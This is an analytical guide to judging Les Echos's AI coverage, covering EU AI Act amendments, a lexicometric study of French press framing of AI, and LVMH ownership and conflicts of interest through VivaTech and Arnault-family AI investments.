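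In July 2025, around fifty European companies, including Mistral, asked the European Commission in an open letter to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission refused, as ActuIA reported. On 19 November, however, it proposed postponing some of the Act's duties in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. A July article on the refusal is therefore accurate but out of date.

The Omnibus caused a second problem with dates, because "Bruxelles" in a French headline may mean the Commission, the member states or the EU as a whole. A headline from November 2025 could report that Brussels was delaying the AI Act when the Commission had only proposed doing so. The Parlement européen (2026) did not vote on the proposal until 16 June 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July. The Commission européenne's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2025) would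 have amended two laws, the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety. The final version, the Conseil de l'Union européenne's *Règlement (UE) 2026/... du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), also amends the regulation on machinery. An article based on the November proposal is therefore not a reliable source for the rules that companies now have to follow.

The EU has postponed only part of the AI Act, mainly the duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications. Those duties now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into regulated products, they start in August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for general-purpose models, which France had resisted in 2023, have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover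 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, Mistral's original target for 2026, the maximum fine would be €30 million.

### Whose voices to look for

Mistral AI now publishes its own policy proposals, including "fast-track mechanisms" for compliance. Mensch and Audrey Herblin-Stoop, the company's head of public affairs, answered questions from members of parliament on 12 May 2026. The transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is free and about twenty pages long, which makes it useful for checking short quotations from Mensch in the press.

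Ministers and officials are harder to identify, because French political reporting often leaves them unnamed. "L'entourage du ministre" means the minister's advisers, but "une source européenne" could work for the Commission, the Parliament or a national government, and each would describe the same negotiation differently. In an article on the Omnibus, a company that wanted the delay and an official who drafted it are on the same side. A researcher, a consumer group or a critical politician might give another view. The Sénat report, for example, has a section on American lobbying, which its heading describes as weakening Europe, whereas another account is that European companies asked for relief and got some.

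On 21 May 2024, the day EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, Les Echos Capital Finance published a guest article, *L'intelligence artificielle, un enjeu de patriotisme technologique* (Attar-Rezvani and Di Giovanni, 2024). Attar-Rezvani and Di Giovanni are partners in the Paris office of Skadden, an American law firm that advises large companies. Capital Finance is a separate, specialist title for people who work on mergers and private investment, so citing the piece as a Les Echos article would be wrong.

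With the three guest authors mentioned earlier, that makes five outsiders writing on AI. Pavie teaches at a business school, Babinet is an entrepreneur and Gomart runs an insurance company. None of the five is a campaigner or a specialist in AI safety. This may reflect who keeps copies more than whom Les Echos invites, since a law firm and a business school have their own reasons to list such articles. Searching the opinion pages for "AI Act" and "règlement IA" and noting each author's employer would give a better picture of whom the paper invites.

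## How to judge its stance on AI

In the decade before ChatGPT, Les Echos published more articles mentioning AI than any other national paper in the largest comparison of French coverage. The study covers 13,795 articles from nine papers, dated January 2012 to June 2022. Les Echos published 4,078 of them, about 30 percent, or an average of about three every two weekdays. La Tribune, the other business daily, published 2,827, Le Figaro 2,405, Le Monde 2,113, and L'Humanité, long the newspaper of the French Communist Party, 268.

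### What the vocabulary of nine papers reveals

The researchers used software that cuts texts into short segments and groups those that tend to contain the same words. For example, segments full of "camera", "police" and "freedoms" would form one group, and segments full of "start-up" and "investor" another. The researchers treated each group as a way of framing AI, and didn't mark articles as favourable or hostile.

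They then measured how far apart the papers were with a formula known as Labbé's intertextual distance. In simplified form, it scales two papers' texts to the same length and compares how often each word occurs:

D = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ| / 2N

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times word i occurs in each paper, and N is the length of each text after scaling. The distance is 0 if both papers use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. If "regulation" occurs 50 times in 100,000 words of one paper and 20 times in 100,000 words of the other, it adds 30 to the sum, which is almost nothing. A large distance therefore comes from many small differences in vocabulary rather than from one fashionable word.

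From 2020 to 2022, French newspapers' coverage of AI split roughly along political lines. Les Echos, Le Figaro and La Tribune wrote more about economics, innovation and national policy. Le Monde, Libération, La Croix and L'Humanité wrote more about facial recognition, civil liberties and the regulation of AI. In those years France was arguing over a security law that let the police film from drones, and several countries brought in biometric surveillance during the pandemic. The papers on the left and centre-left treated AI partly as a question of what the state may do to citizens, while Les Echos mostly treated it as a question of what companies and the economy can do with it.

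One of the two papers that fit neither group is Aujourd'hui en France, the national edition of Le Parisien. LVMH has owned it since 2015, so it shared an owner with Les Echos throughout the period. Le Figaro and La Tribune had other owners. This suggests that a paper's readers and subject matter shape how it writes about AI more than its owner does, although a popular daily and a business daily would use different vocabulary whoever owned them.

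The study has several limits as a guide to Les Echos today. Its data end five months before ChatGPT's release, so they also predate Mistral and the main fights over the AI Act. The researchers searched for "intelligence artificielle" and "deep learning" but left out the abbreviation "IA" because it would have brought in irrelevant articles, so they missed pieces that never spell the term out. Similar vocabulary also doesn't show that articles share an opinion, since one that praises a subsidy for AI startups uses much the same words as one that calls it a waste of money.

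The researchers' best-known conclusion, that government and industry set the agenda, also needs care. From 2016 to 2019, about 23 percent of the press material was about government announcements, AI conferences and support for startups, and another 18 percent was about the economics of AI and the American and Chinese technology giants. The names that most often appeared together were those of technology companies, ministers and EU bodies, carmakers, and defence and aerospace groups. The environmental impact of AI and the poorly paid work of labelling its training data did not emerge as themes.

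These results are for the nine papers together, so it would be wrong to quote them as results for Les Echos. But Les Echos and La Tribune supplied half of the articles, so the "French press" in this study is largely the business press. The figures for general newspapers alone might be quite different.

### Opinion pieces on sovereignty, jobs and risk

The free-to-read opinion pieces from 2024 to 2026 only partly fit what one would expect from the split into two camps, namely support for business, calls for Europe to catch up and little concern about harm. Outsiders wrote nearly all of them, so they show whom Les Echos publishes, not what it argues itself.

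The expectation holds up best on digital sovereignty. A piece hosted by Network Law Review (2025), which seems to have run in Les Echos, explains why it is hard for latecomers to catch up in AI. The large models behind chatbots benefit from increasing returns. A model with many users attracts developers, who build compatible applications, and its owner can more easily obtain exclusive data and sign partnerships, all of which brings in more users. If that is right, buying European for its own sake won't be enough, because a European model that few people use will still fall further behind.

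The same page links to two more opinion pieces, one calling for digital sovereignty built around AI and the other describing AI as the key to Europe's technological competitiveness. All three assume that Europe should want its own AI. One of the linked addresses contains the phrase "for a sovereign and frugal Europe", so at least one contributor seems to have raised the environmental impact that was missing from the earlier press coverage.

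On AI adoption, Vincent Luciani, chief executive and co-founder of the consultancy Artefact, says that time is running out because the United States is accelerating and China is investing heavily. He wants lower financial barriers to AI, training for managers and employees, and help with deployment for small and medium-sized companies. Artefact sells advice on data and AI, so it would gain from these policies. His argument may still be right, but the author's job matters as much as the text in a piece like this.

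Luciani's remedy also shows the difference between "pro-business" and "pro-market", since reducing financial barriers usually means that the state pays part of the bill. Les Echos has an economically liberal tradition, but on AI its contributors often want more government, provided that it helps companies.

The economist Frédéric Cherbonnier is harder to classify. In *AI* (Cherbonnier, 2024), which Les Echos published on 20 November 2024 and the Toulouse School of Economics reposted in English, he expects the technology to help societies innovate and sees "reason to be optimistic". He is much less certain about employment, writing that nobody can say whether AI will benefit everyone or destroy jobs on a large scale and reward only some highly qualified people. He cites the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu in support. Cherbonnier thinks the outcome depends heavily on labour rules, taxes, education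 and vocational training. Here Les Echos, the country's main business daily, published an argument for public intervention that doesn't assume growth will help those who lose out.

Pavie's warning that nobody can answer for what AI does is clearer evidence against the view that Les Echos enthusiastically supports AI. The warning is closer to the concerns the vocabulary study found in Le Monde and Libération than to those it found in Les Echos. An editor who wanted only good news about AI would have had no reason to publish it.

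Even so, Pavie writes about who answers for harm rather than how great the harm could be. This sample is weakest on catastrophic risk, the danger that AI could kill very large numbers of people or escape human control, because none of the pieces above makes it the main subject. Such warnings had become news in the French press by 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter about autonomous weapons, though the signatories' fame may have counted for as much as their argument. Readers can find out how Les Echos handles the subject by searching its archive for "superintelligence", "risque existentiel" and "perte de contrôle" (loss of control) and noting which part of the paper each result comes from. If the results are mostly guest pieces, the newsroom has been treating the danger as a debate for outsiders, whereas reports by its own technology journalists that put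 questions to the companies would mean it treats the danger as news.

The news pages are not always enthusiastic either. Boone's report on unpredictable AI bills and the paper's coverage of the NewsGuard tests were bad news for companies that sell AI. But both stories address customers' concerns about what AI costs and whether it works. The most plausible reading is that Les Echos is interested in AI mainly as an economic opportunity, is willing to doubt the returns, and gives less room to people who question whether the technology should be built or used at all. Much of the evidence is old or written by outsiders, so a count of the paper's editorials since 2023 could overturn that reading.

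### The owner and the newsroom

Journalists at Les Echos went on strike in 2007 to oppose the paper's sale to LVMH. LVMH was one of the largest companies they covered, and it already owned their direct competitor, La Tribune, which it then sold. The newsroom obtained guarantees of independence, including the right to reject a candidate for newsroom director.

That right lets journalists influence who becomes newsroom director, but not whether a director leaves. Nicolas Barré left the post in March 2023. Journalists protested, and French press reports linked his departure to articles that had displeased Arnault, including a favourable review of a book about Vincent Bolloré, another billionaire who owns media companies. If the reports are right, Arnault's sensitivities extend well beyond LVMH, and outsiders can't know all of them.

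LVMH has since bought more of the business press. It took over L'Opinion and L'Agefi and then, around the end of 2025, Croque Futur, the publisher of Challenges. Croque Futur also publishes two science magazines, Sciences et Avenir and La Recherche, so someone who reads about a new AI model in Les Echos and then turns to Sciences et Avenir for a scientific opinion is reading two titles with the same owner.

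More than sixty holders of press cards left Croque Futur over the summer of 2026, according to Paquette (2026), in *Challenges, Sciences et Avenir*. The journalists' unions put the losses at nearly half the group's journalists, counting those about to go. The unions also say that the new owner has terminated Challenges's editorial charter, which protected its independence. The departures are weaker evidence than the end of the charter. French law lets journalists resign with severance pay when their publication changes hands, so some of the sixty may have left for the money or for a better job. Ending a charter of independence is a management decision and is harder to explain innocently.

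Reporters Without Borders and two unions had gone to court in December 2025, shortly before the takeover. They relied on the European Media Freedom Act, which requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence. France had no procedure for this. On 27 July 2026 the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, rejected their case, as the unions reported two days later in SNJ's *Concentration des médias* (2026). The judges held that only parliament could create such a procedure, so neither the prime minister nor the culture minister could do it by decree, and that the court could not force the government to introduce a bill.

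The court ruled on who may write the rules. It did not find that the purchase was harmless, so the ruling was not a victory for LVMH on the substance. The remaining national rules date from a 1986 law, and according to an Assemblée nationale report, government inspectors had already described them as obsolete in 2022.

A separate complaint was still open at the end of July. The unions, supported by Reporters Without Borders, have asked the competition authority to find that LVMH is abusing a dominant position in the economic press. The SNJ describes a risk of "quasi-monopoly", but it is a party to the dispute, and at least one competing title, La Tribune, is outside the group. Even a decision against LVMH would not establish that anyone had interfered with an article, because the complaint concerns market power.

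On 26 July 2026, the day before the ruling, LVMH's press office posted a three-page letter from Arnault replying to six Le Monde articles about his business empire, his succession and his influence over the media. The letter was not a reply to the unions' lawsuit. According to Journal du Net's *Bernard Arnault publie une lettre de colère sur X* (2026), he sarcastically thanked Le Monde for bringing out the heavy artillery and complained that it had punished his openness in agreeing to meet its reporters.

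In August, Arnault cancelled five pages of advertising in Le Monde and its magazine in retaliation for the series, according to La Lettre's *Bernard Arnault punit Le Monde en supprimant des pages de publicité* (2026). LVMH later returned as an advertiser but spent less. This response is more informative than the letter. Arnault does not control Le Monde, but he does control Les Echos, whose journalists can read about how he retaliated.

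There is also a case for the owner. Les Echos loses money, and his ability to absorb the losses keeps a large newsroom employed. Most AI stories have little to do with luxury goods, so he has less reason to care about them than the head of a telecoms or cloud company. His press titles also don't act as a bloc. Paquette describes a power struggle between Michèle Benbunan, who has run Les Echos, Le Parisien and Challenges since early 2026, and Nicolas Beytout, who runs L'Opinion and L'Agefi. As a result, the weekly Capital Finance is moving from Les Echos to L'Agefi, and some specialist reporting on AI funding rounds will probably move with it.

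### VivaTech and the family's AI investments

The Les Echos group has a more direct interest in the AI industry than its ownership by a luxury company would suggest. In 2016 it and the advertising group Publicis founded VivaTech, a large technology fair held in Paris each June. Many of the exhibitors and sponsors who pay to be there are companies that Tech-Médias covers. The fair also produces news that a business daily could hardly ignore. In June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia used it to present Mistral's move into computing power, with Macron on stage beside the heads of both companies. Covering such announcements means reporting on an event that the paper's parent group helps organise.

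The Arnault family also invests in AI. In 2024 its venture capital firm, Aglaé Ventures, invested in H, a Paris startup that builds AI agents, and Photoroom, a French company whose app edits product photographs. An article in Les Echos about either company should mention the connection.

Arnault's connection to Mistral is less direct. Mistral named no Arnault fund among the investors in its September 2025 round. But Xavier Niel, the founder of Iliad and partner of Arnault's daughter Delphine, invested in Mistral's first round in 2023, and Iliad pledged €3 billion at the summit. This family tie is relevant when reading a profile of Niel or a comparison of Mistral with its rivals, though it is not a financial interest of the newspaper and few papers would disclose it in a routine report on a funding round.

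### What evidence of influence would look like

The strongest evidence of interference in AI coverage would be an email asking for changes to an AI story, a journalist who says that an editor dropped one, or a public protest by the journalists' society about a particular article. No such case has come to light. The disputes of 2007 and 2023 did not begin with AI coverage, and the unions, which had every reason to list the damage done at LVMH's titles, did not mention any such case in their July 2026 statement. This is some evidence against interference, but it is limited because journalists who avoid a subject to stay out of trouble leave no emails that would show it.

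A pattern in the coverage would be weaker evidence, but outsiders can look for it. A good test is the startup H, which lost three of its five founders in August 2024, about three months after announcing a $220 million funding round. Readers can check how soon and how prominently Les Echos reported the departures, and whether it mentioned Aglaé's stake, then compare this with its coverage of similar trouble at French startups in which the family has no money. One late or gentle article would prove little, but a dozen would be hard to explain innocently if other companies did not get the same treatment.

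Coverage of VivaTech requires a different comparison, because companies save their announcements for the fair and exhibitors can be expected to get more articles in June. It would be suspicious if sponsors got interviews and long profiles while companies with equally important news but no stand got only a paragraph.

French media owners have invested widely in AI, so it also matters which newspaper Les Echos is compared with. The shipping group CMA CGM bought La Tribune in 2023 and signed a €100 million agreement with Mistral in 2025, which gives La Tribune a closer commercial link to Mistral than Les Echos has. Niel was for years a leading shareholder in Le Monde. Reuters or the Financial Times is a better comparison for coverage of Mistral, although neither covers small French startups in depth.

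On present evidence, an AI story in Les Echos deserves most suspicion when it concerns a company in Aglaé's portfolio, a major sponsor of VivaTech, or LVMH's use of AI. In a report on the AI Act or an American laboratory, slant is more likely to come from the business outlook of the paper and its readers than from intervention by the owner.
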